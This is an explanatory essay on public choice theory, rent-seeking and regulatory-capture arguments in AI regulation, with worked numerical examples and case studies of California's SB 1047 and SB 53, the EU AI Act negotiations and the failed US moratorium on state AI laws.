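# Public choice theory and government-failure arguments in AI regulation

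## Public choice theory and the comparison of market failure with government failure

Public choice theory is the economic analysis of political decisions. Economists who use it assume that voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests, as people in markets do. Sceptics of AI regulation use the theory to ask what a real regulator, as opposed to an ideal one, would do with power over AI companies. Some supporters of regulation use the same theory to argue that governments should adopt rules early and shield them from political pressure.

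Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call on the US Congress to establish a new expert agency. The policy researcher Dean Ball had already described how such a body might go wrong in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional about a bill then pending in California. Ball imagined working at an agency set up to police catastrophic risks from AI models. If few such risks appeared, the staff would still want to prove their worth, and groups whose members' jobs AI threatened, such as teachers' unions, would have reasons to steer them towards AI in schools. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

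Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Licensing requires official approval of a developer or model before training or release. A compute threshold applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Ball (2025) objects in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models as the frontier advances. California, New York and Illinois have so far chosen lighter requirements. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), their frontier laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

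### The Calculus of Consent

The founding text of the sceptics' tradition is *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962), which set out to explain political organisation with the tools of economics. It gave rise to the Virginia school, the branch of public choice theory that stresses constitutional rules. Anthony Downs wrote on voters, Mancur Olson on organised groups and George Stigler on regulated industries. All three worked outside the Virginia school, though writers on AI regulation often treat all these thinkers as one school.

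Buchanan and Tullock used the term "methodological individualism" for their method, which explains what a group does through the choices of its members, because only individuals make choices. They distinguished this from individualism as a view of how society ought to be organised, and one can use the method whether or not one holds that view. Munger (2026), writing for Econlib, illustrates the method with the sentence "The government decided to raise taxes", which explains nothing until one knows who introduced the bill, who let it through committee and who will comply or seek an exemption. Similarly, "the government should regulate AI" leaves out the people who would make these choices.

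The book's most disputed assumption, made in the chapter *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, is that the average person acts on the same scale of values in the market and in politics. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why someone should "shift his psychological and moral gears" on moving from one to the other. But they expected the assumption to yield less in the study of politics than in the study of markets, and they allowed that people often identify with the larger groups they belong to. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan later defended the assumption on methodological grounds in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*. They argued that an analyst who assumes people have different motives in markets and in politics cannot separate the effect of a change in institutions from the effect of the change in motives, so the burden of proof lies with anyone who assumes that motives differ.

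Assuming that people have the same motives in markets and politics does not imply that officials are selfish. Munger treats motives as mixed in both settings and attributes differences in behaviour to the rules. For example, a shopper's purchase usually determines what the shopper gets, while a single vote almost never decides an election. The assumption does not favour companies either. Any case for trusting an executive at an AI developer more than an official at an AI agency, or the reverse, has to rest on the incentives each of them faces.

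Buchanan and Tullock then turned from particular policies to the rules for making them. They defined a constitution as a set of rules that people agree on in advance and then act within. When choosing these rules, a person does not know which later votes she will win or lose, so self-interest leads her towards rules that serve people generally. The few firms that build frontier AI models often lack this uncertainty, because they can tell in advance which side of a proposed threshold they will fall on. A debate over thresholds is therefore not a constitutional choice in this sense.

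The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* uses two cost functions to work out how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. Let *N* be the size of the group and *Nₐ* the number who must agree. External costs, *C*, are the costs a person expects to bear because of other people's actions, including group decisions against her interest. They fall as *Nₐ* rises and reach zero under unanimity, when she can veto anything that would harm her. Decision-making costs, *D*, are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with *Nₐ*, and steeply as it approaches *N*. When fewer than *N* members must agree, the others can replace one who demands too much, but under unanimity every member's consent is necessary, so each gains by holding out. The best rule is the value of *Nₐ* that minimizes *C* + *D*.

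Some invented figures for a group of 100 people show the shape of the argument.

| Number who must agree | External costs | Decision-making costs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| 51 | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| 67 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

A two-thirds rule does best here. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing in their analysis that gives a simple majority special standing. Suppose that leaving the activity to private decision would cost each person 70. Collective action is then worthwhile under the four middle rules in the table, but not if any one member can commit the group or if everyone must consent. Whether to hand a matter to government therefore depends on how government will decide it.

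Even under the best rule, external costs in the table are 20. Buchanan and Tullock warned against treating this as an argument against government. By calling the costs positive, they wrote, "we are not saying that collective action is inefficient or undesirable". A total of 40 is still better than 70. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter, they complain that economists had written at length about the costs that private firms impose on others and almost nothing about the costs that a majority imposes on a minority. A factory's smoke and an unwanted tax both affect people who did not agree to them. Brennan (2012), in *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent*, spells out the resulting test, that government action is warranted only where the market failure exceeds the sum of both costs under the best available rule.

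The analysis also suggests that some AI rules need broader support than others. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to demand wider agreement the closer a collective decision came to confiscating established rights. By that reasoning, a licensing requirement that can stop a company from training a model needs more consent, or firmer legal limits, than a duty to publish a safety plan.

### Market failure, government failure and the nirvana fallacy

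A market failure occurs when private exchange leaves possible gains unrealised, for instance because a firm does not bear the harm it causes others. A government failure occurs when government action, given the incentives and knowledge of those who carry it out, wastes resources or leaves people worse off than a feasible alternative would. The Advocates' *Regulation Without Romance* quotes Buchanan's description of public choice as a set of theories of governmental failure that offset the earlier theories of market failure.

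Advocates of AI regulation mainly allege two market failures. One is harm to third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The cost of developing the product does not include the harm to the victims. The other is racing between developers. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, so each company has reason to test less than all of them would prefer.

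Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all of them. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, and each gains by arriving first. In the baseline scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on the share of computation that goes to research would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 per cent. The 75 per cent is a scenario input, not an estimate of the actual risk, so the direction of the change deserves more weight than its size. The common rule is a benchmark, set at the research share that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, rather than a forecast of what a legislature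 would enact.

The economist Harold Demsetz attacked that last step, from a flaw in the market to a remedy that works as designed. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), he called it the "nirvana approach"; most economists now say "nirvana fallacy". He was responding to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms would invest too little in invention and that government or some other non-profit body should therefore pay for it. Demsetz replied that nobody can tell from examining the market alone whether government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares the mistake to that of a skating judge who watches one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other.

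Demsetz named three errors that the approach invites. People assume that an alternative they have not examined would work better. They treat a remedy as free, when its cost may explain why nobody has supplied it. And they measure institutions against what would happen if people were different, for example if insured people took as much care as uninsured people. The alternative is to compare real institutions with one another and choose the one that comes closest to the desired result. Demsetz did not claim that the market is always the best choice.

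Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds all three errors in AI policy. Zhang argues that proposals for licensing and auditing focus on AI companies' profit motive and overlook the government's lack of technical expertise and slow response. This is fair as a demand for evidence. But Zhang also writes that companies under sufficient market forces will voluntarily keep making their systems safer, which appears to be the "grass is greener" error in the market's favor. The *International AI Safety Report* found only limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

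Suppose that unregulated AI would cause losses of 100 units. An ideal regulation would reduce those losses to 20 and cost 10 to run and obey. A realistic regulation, which officials write under pressure and enforce unevenly, would leave losses of 60 and cost more than 10.

| Option | Remaining loss | Cost of regulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ideal regulation | 20 | 10 | 30 |
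| Realistic regulation, lower cost | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Realistic regulation, higher cost | 60 | 50 | 110 |

The ideal total of 30, which makes regulation look like an easy choice, is not achievable. If realistic regulation costs 30, its total is 90, which is far worse than the ideal but still better than the 100 from doing nothing. If it costs 50, its total is 110, which is worse than doing nothing. The break-even cost is 40. Such costs can take forms other than paperwork. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of companies that build on another firm's model, finds that minimum safety rules raise investment in safety, but that strict ones cut profits and so might slow adoption or drive the model's provider out of the market.

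The comparison depends a good deal on what counts as failure. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines regulatory failure as missing the stated objectives or doing net harm. If a legislature had promised to bring losses down to 20, the cheaper realistic rule would fail by this definition because it would miss that objective badly, but repealing it would raise the total from 90 to 100.

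### The sceptics' argument in three premises

With these pieces in place, the public choice case against AI regulation runs as follows:

1. Officials follow the incentives of their positions.
2. On AI, those incentives diverge from the public interest.
3. The resulting rules would be worse than the feasible alternatives.

Therefore governments should not adopt them.

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) gives one of the fullest statements of the argument. Tabarrok writes that governments have strong incentives to think short-term, compete militarily and favour small, well-organised groups. Officials will tend to neglect the harm from a global catastrophe because most of it would fall outside their own country and after the next election. Tabarrok concedes that private incentives are also far from perfect and competition may push AI forward too fast, but wants a reason to believe that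 governments can reliably improve on them.

Even if this account of officials is entirely correct, it predicts only that a regulation will remove 40 units of loss where an ideal one would remove 80, at several times the ideal cost. That description fits both the rule with a total of 90 and the rule with a total of 110, but only the second is worse than no regulation. The claims about incentives therefore can't show by themselves that regulation would be worse than doing nothing. Managers of AI companies also follow the incentives of their positions, and harm to third parties and racing pull those incentives away from the public interest. If that were enough to disqualify an institution, it would disqualify the companies as well as the regulators, even though someone has to make the decisions.

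A commenter on Tabarrok's essay raised roughly this objection, asking why anyone should entrust the risk to firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms handle the future better than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects its later earnings. A retiring farmer who has exhausted the soil, for example, gets less for the farm. This answer applies to harm that the owner bears, but not to harm that falls on others, such as a neighbour whose well the farmer poisons. The alleged market failures in AI involve harm to others.

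The argument therefore depends on the claim that actual rules would be worse, and Tabarrok does offer evidence for it. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power until it stagnated while they raced to build nuclear weapons. The US National Environmental Policy Act, once a victory for environmentalists, now obstructs clean energy, with exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms. The environmental example bears directly on licensing because it shows a permit system undermining its original purpose. The nuclear example is weaker because, as one reader replied, a government can spend heavily on military AI however much it restricts commercial developers. Harm that would occur with or without the regulation does not affect the comparison.

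Other critics accept the sceptics' view of government but reject their conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation know how often it misfires, and favour it because they expect a world without it to go even worse. Richard Ngo, another participant, answered that people who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent should fear rules designed by people who put it above 80, since those rules might bring about totalitarianism or hand the technical work to less competent governments. Their dispute is largely about the first row of the table, the loss without regulation. If regulation still removes 40 per cent of that loss and adds 30 of its own, but the unregulated loss is 50 instead of 100, the total is 60 with regulation and 50 without it. Under the same assumptions about officials, regulation gives the lower total only when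 the unregulated loss is above 75.

Regulation also has to be compared with private alternatives, as well as with doing nothing. Ball proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who opt in, in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would require AI companies to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. If such a scheme left losses of 70 and cost 10, its total of 80 would be lower than the 90 for realistic regulation, and the sceptics' third premise would be true even though regulation improved on an unregulated market. But the private schemes need the same scrutiny as the public ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that getting the most out of insurers for catastrophic AI risks would involve inducing a specialised monopoly insurer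 to form for a few major developers. Officials would probably have to bring this about, so their incentives belong in the comparison too.

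## Rent-seeking and regulatory capture in AI licensing

The cost of a regulation includes what companies spend trying to shape it. In the earlier example, the cheaper realistic regulation beat no regulation by only 10 units, so lobbying that used up more than 10 units would make no regulation the better option. Rent-seeking means spending resources to win a privilege from government instead of producing something of value. Licensing encourages it because a licence that competitors struggle to get is worth money to the companies that already hold one.

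### Tullock's contest model

Gordon Tullock described the cost of rent-seeking in 1967, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. Economists had repeatedly measured very little harm from monopolies and tariffs. One estimate put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 per cent of national product. These studies treated a monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from its customers, which leaves society no poorer. Tullock asked what a firm would spend to get that profit. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) gives the example of a firm that can earn a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to force out its rivals. The firm will spend the money, and its accounts will show a profit of only $1 because the other $99 went into the struggle. Tullock was mainly interested in protection that firms obtain from government. Anne Krueger named the activity rent-seeking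 in 1974.

In 1980 Tullock modelled the struggle as a kind of lottery, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, set out the mathematics. Let *n* rivals compete for a prize *V*, and let *X* be their total spending. A firm that spends *x* can expect to gain *Vx*/*X* − *x*. It keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so *X* = *nx*, and each spends

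*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Suppose four AI labs compete for a licensing advantage worth $8 billion, such as a technical standard written around the winner's own methods. Each spends 8 × 3/16 = $1.5 billion, so together they spend $6 billion, three quarters of the prize. A one-in-four chance of $8 billion is worth $2 billion, so each lab expects to gain $0.5 billion after its spending. If all four agreed to spend only $1 million each, their chances would stay the same and they would save nearly the whole $6 billion, but any one of them could gain by breaking the agreement. The share of the prize wasted grows with the number of rivals, from half with two labs to 90 per cent with ten.

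Actual political spending is far lower than this, as Tullock pointed out, and the puzzle is now known as the Tullock paradox. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, a year in which the US government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. Only part of that revenue is profit, but even a tenth of it would be about a thousand times the donations. Sugar producers gave $192,000 in 1985 and kept a programme worth more than $5 billion to them over five years. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that campaign giving is mostly a form of political participation by individuals, who supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections. Including lobbying, which their figures omit, would narrow the gap.

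Tullock had two explanations of his own. The first is that voters punish politicians for open gifts to an industry, so favours have to be disguised and less valuable. The second is that members of an interest group leave the lobbying to one another. This matters for licensing because a barrier to entry protects all the established companies. Hillman and Ursprung give a formula for a contest between two groups whose members each decide separately how much to contribute. If a single member's stake is *v*₁ in the first group and *v*₂ in the second, total spending is *v*₁*v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂), and the first group wins with probability *v*₁/(*v*₁ + *v*₂).

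Suppose the licence would give each of the four labs $2 billion and cost each of 100 startups $80 million. Both sides have $8 billion at stake, but each lab has 25 times as much at stake as each startup. Total spending falls from $6 billion to about $77 million, and the labs win 96 per cent of the time. The resulting rule may therefore be very harmful to the losers even when little is spent on the contest. Low estimates of waste can also be wrong. Leppälä (2021), in *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest*, finds that they are compatible with a higher total when several groups can win a share of the prize.

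### Stigler on what industries want from government

George Stigler was one of the editors who rejected Tullock's 1967 paper, saying its ideas were already well known. His own *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the most influential account of how industries use regulation. It argues that industries "as a rule" obtain regulation for themselves and that the regulation then works mainly to their advantage. It lists four things an industry may seek from government: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitutes or encourage complementary products, and price-fixing.

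George Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a barrier keeps them out. He used this to explain why American oil refiners wanted import quotas rather than cash. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. By the same reasoning, an established AI developer should prefer demanding licence requirements over a subsidy for computing power, which new developers could also claim.

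Stigler's main statistical evidence concerned the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. He found that limits were stricter in states where the average rail haul was short, since trucks competed best on short journeys, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. The railways' influence was clear in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck serving one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck serving two or more, and so competing with the railway, could carry only 7,000. Stigler also studied when states began to license occupations such as beauty work, law and dentistry. Larger occupations generally obtained licensing earlier, which he read as a sign of political strength, though he called these results "not robust".

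Carrigan and Coglianese review the criticisms of Stigler's theory in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Two sets of state laws are far too little evidence for his phrase "as a rule", and businesses often fight regulation and lose. The evidence also fits a public-interest explanation. Sparsely populated states may have had both longer rail hauls and less danger from heavy trucks, and states may have licensed large occupations first because more customers needed protection. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, removing the kind of barriers that Stigler expected industries to defend.

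Sam Peltzman, Stigler's former student, changed the theory in 1976 to allow for several groups with influence. His regulator seeks the greatest total political support, so it stops granting an industry further favours when they would lose more support among everyone else than they would gain from the industry. In the AI example, such a regulator might grant the labs an advantage worth $3 billion instead of $8 billion, and by Tullock's formula the labs would together spend $2.25 billion competing for it. In a later essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman argues that industries usually resist the creation of a regulator but go on to play a large part in what it does. If he is right, an AI company's opposition to a bill is weak evidence of who will influence the resulting agency ten years later.

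### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists explains how a rule that benefits an industry can win public support. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers had a financial reason to keep the ban in place because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups could support the same rule without meeting or liking each other.

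Yandle applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could withdraw the licence. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also supported licensing and compared it to a driving test. Yandle suggests that Altman is both the Baptist and the bootlegger, because he appeals to public safety while OpenAI would profit if it helped to write standards that later companies had to meet. Yandle allows that Altman may be sincere, and the theory works equally well if he is. The theory is therefore a weak test of any particular proposal, since almost every safety rule has some moral supporters and benefits some company. It can identify a possible beneficiary, but someone still has to measure the actual gain.

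The investor Marc Andreessen made the accusation more bluntly. His June 2023 essay has a section called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen 2023), and a month later Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying big companies "want a government-protected cartel". Altman had said in May that rules should apply above a capability threshold and leave startups and open-source models alone. Two years later, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Andreessen also had a financial interest, because his firm invests in startups that licensing might burden.

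In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Anthropic had backed California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to publish safety information and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder, it was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly (*Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company would have preferred a federal standard but Congress had not acted, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help everyone. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, responded that AI's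 effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025).

Clark's answer addresses the economic charge more directly than Amodei's. The heavier duties in SB 53 fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes Anthropic and excludes nearly every startup. Sacks could still argue that the law encourages other states to pass stricter ones. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the accusation in August 2026, saying that Anthropic wanted regulation that only Anthropic could easily obey. A demanding licence would fit that description better than SB 53 does.

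### Philanthropy and policy fellowships

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation. It accepts that many of them are sincere, but argues that their warnings make it politically easier for lawmakers to pass rules that suit large developers. Critics most often name Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, as the funder. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and towards licensing, which they said would help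 the leading labs.

The alleged private gain comes from Open Philanthropy's ties to those labs. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its leader at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The OpenAI grant earns no return, but a stake in Anthropic would gain value from a rule that held back its competitors. Horizon replies that its programme is nonpartisan and that the host offices choose their fellows and direct their work. Open Philanthropy had also made AI risk a priority by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, which counts against a purely financial motive.

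A foundation without a profit motive can still be an interest group. Its staff want particular policies, and paying for expertise in short-staffed congressional offices is an effective way to gain influence. If they overestimate the danger, the public may get bad rules even though the staff don't profit from them. To show that the fellowships serve the labs, critics would need to find that offices with fellows write different bills than similar offices without fellows, and that the differences favour Anthropic or OpenAI over their rivals.

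### Licensing for everyone and compute thresholds

Whether a rule protects large companies depends mostly on who has to obey it. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year regardless of a developer's size.

| | Large lab | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Cost if every developer needs a licence | $10 million (0.1% of revenue) | $10 million (50% of revenue) |
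| Cost if the rule covers only the largest developers | $10 million (0.1% of revenue) | Nothing |

Universal licensing would cripple the startup but barely affect the lab, so the lab might welcome it. The narrower rule puts the lab at a slight disadvantage. Stigler's work gives a reason to expect exemptions for small firms. He observed that they have more influence in politics than in the market, and that the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, against 3.8 per cent for the largest.

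California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, took the narrower approach. It would have required safety plans and audits, but not a licence, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered versions of those models that another developer had modified using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million. A startup that trained its own model for $20 million would have been exempt. The bill's Baptists included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group that had received money from Open Philanthropy. Most of the supposed bootleggers did not support the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but only after winning amendments.

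Ball's objection that a fixed compute threshold covers more ordinary models over time is a strong one against a rule based on computation alone. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $12.5 million in 2030, within reach of many small companies. SB 1047 largely avoided this problem because a newly trained model also had to pass the $100 million mark, which would rise with inflation. But the bill would therefore not have covered a cheap but dangerous new model, and Newsom cited its focus on the largest models as a reason for his veto. Startups could also suffer indirectly if the rule discouraged a company like Meta from releasing models that they build on. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute threshold, so every large developer would have had a reason to lobby it at the later stage, when Peltzman expects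 industry to do best.

### What would prove capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, requires more evidence of capture than a company's support for a rule. Anyone alleging capture has to establish what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and helped to cause the move. The book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a replacement, from weak capture, where influence reduces the benefit of a rule that is still worth having. By that comparison, only strong capture would justify repeal.

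None of the accusations made from 2023 to 2025 meets this standard. Congress never created the licensing agency Altman proposed, so there is no policy to examine. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, but Sacks would still have to show that the law harms the public and that Anthropic's influence produced it.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews about regulatory capture with congressional staff, academics, and members of think tanks and advocacy groups who work on AI policy. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and most interviewees were in the United States. Most did not think that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. A majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One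 said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that AI companies had not yet found a way to make money from their products, which is no longer true.

Interviewees most often named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, as an important channel for industry influence. It came up in 15 interviews, followed by direct advocacy in 13, industry influence on academics in 10, control of information in nine, and the prestige of industry figures and influence over the media in seven each. These counts reflect opinions, some of which the interviewer may have prompted by showing people a list of possible channels before asking which mattered. Nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models took part. Even so, the interviews show that the usual accusation leaves out a lot, including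 that companies can also capture a rule by lobbying to weaken it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one possible channel of regulatory capture, the control of information, using 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. Language models extracted the evidence that each comment cited. Businesses cited less evidence than any other type of organisation, the opposite of what would be expected if they were overwhelming regulators with technical material. Among comments of equal length, those from government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so some firms may leave the formal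 argument to them.

Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, 5 per cent of the total, made 54.8 per cent of the self-citations, and they included 10 businesses, 13 civil society groups and nine universities. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information. They could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not led to regulation. A company can also describe its unreleased systems to an official in a private meeting, where it need not cite anything and outsiders cannot check its claims.

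## Interest groups, voters and future generations in AI policy

Companies lobby both for and against rules, and they tend to be better organised than the public. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The members of a group may all want the same thing, but if each will get it whether or not she contributes, each has reason to let the others contribute instead. This collective action problem gets worse as the group gets larger.

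Suppose an AI rule would cost 300 million people $10 each and give three firms $0.9 billion each. The public would lose $3 billion and the firms would gain $2.7 billion, leaving the country $0.3 billion worse off. If a $30 million campaign could defeat the rule, each person could contribute 10 cents and end up $9.90 better off. But one person's 10 cents makes almost no difference to the campaign, and if it succeeds without her, she saves the whole $10. Any one of the firms could pay for a $30 million campaign supporting the rule and still come out $870 million ahead if it passed.

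Olson accepted that large groups sometimes organise. A union can make workers pay dues, and a professional association can offer members insurance or a journal that others can't get. He conceded that his theory was less useful for philanthropic causes, where people give without expecting a return. This matters for AI policy because donors with moral motives pay for much of the campaigning on safety.

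### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. It would have banned some uses of AI, put strict rules on "high-risk" uses and left most others alone. A model like OpenAI's GPT-3 did not clearly fit any of these categories, because people can use it for many different purposes.

OpenAI wanted to keep such models out of the high-risk class. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, describes a seven-page paper that the company sent to European officials in September 2022, opposing an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment but put duties on the developers of foundation models, which are models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. According to Corporate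 Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), developers would have had to account to regulators for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and those with generative models would also have had to summarise their copyrighted training data.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups 12 and academics one. Olson would have expected roughly this imbalance. But the count measures access, and lobbyists with access do not always persuade the people they meet. Members of the Parliament also met mostly with industry in the months before their June vote and still voted for the new duties.

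The Parliament then had to agree a final text with the member states. Microsoft asked for the removal of references to independent experts, and Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would at first carry no sanctions.

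Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) attributes much of this to Mistral AI, a French startup with 22 employees, founded that April. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had called for more regulation of AI when he was the French minister for digital affairs, but he now wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European large language models. The German startup Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries in Berlin between June and November. It argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves, and the German government adopted this argument.

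The December 2023 deal dropped most of the Parliament's duties on foundation models, including checks on fundamental rights. It kept transparency rules for general-purpose models, with lighter duties for many open-source ones. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable for us". But France, Germany and Italy did not get a law that relied on codes of conduct alone. The final text also still requires a summary of training data, although Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed copyright disclosure.

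The firms in this fight wanted weaker rules rather than barriers to entry. Cédric O's complaint implied that the Parliament's text would protect the big American developers from European rivals. If that protection had been worth more to Google and Microsoft than the cost of compliance, they should have welcomed the text, but they tried to weaken it. The case therefore supports Olson's general point about organised interests better than it supports Stigler's claim that industries seek control of entry.

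Mistral's campaign also helped its larger competitors, whose own lobbying had faded by the end of the negotiations, according to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi. Olson expected firms to leave lobbying to one another in this way, though he expected the largest to end up doing most of it. Mistral had an advantage over Google because the French government wanted a national AI champion, so France might have taken much the same position without any lobbying. Europeans lost from the deletion of the duties only if those duties would have prevented more harm than they cost, which records of meetings can't show.

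### The moratorium on state AI laws

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. AI companies argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow development. In 2025 the Republican senator Ted Cruz backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. The ban was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House's technology advisers supported it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

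A concentrated interest lost overwhelmingly, but the vote looks more like one organised interest defeating another than a victory for unorganised consumers. It therefore seems to be weaker evidence against Olson than it first appears. Inside Privacy lists among the opponents legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. These officials had staff, access to senators and powers of their own to lose. Axios (2025) adds that some Republicans valued their states' existing AI laws and feared for popular internet grants that the measure put at risk.

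The opposition was also weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz had reached a deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn to cut the ban to five years and exempt some state laws. The measure collapsed only after Blackburn abandoned the deal, and even Cruz then voted to remove it.

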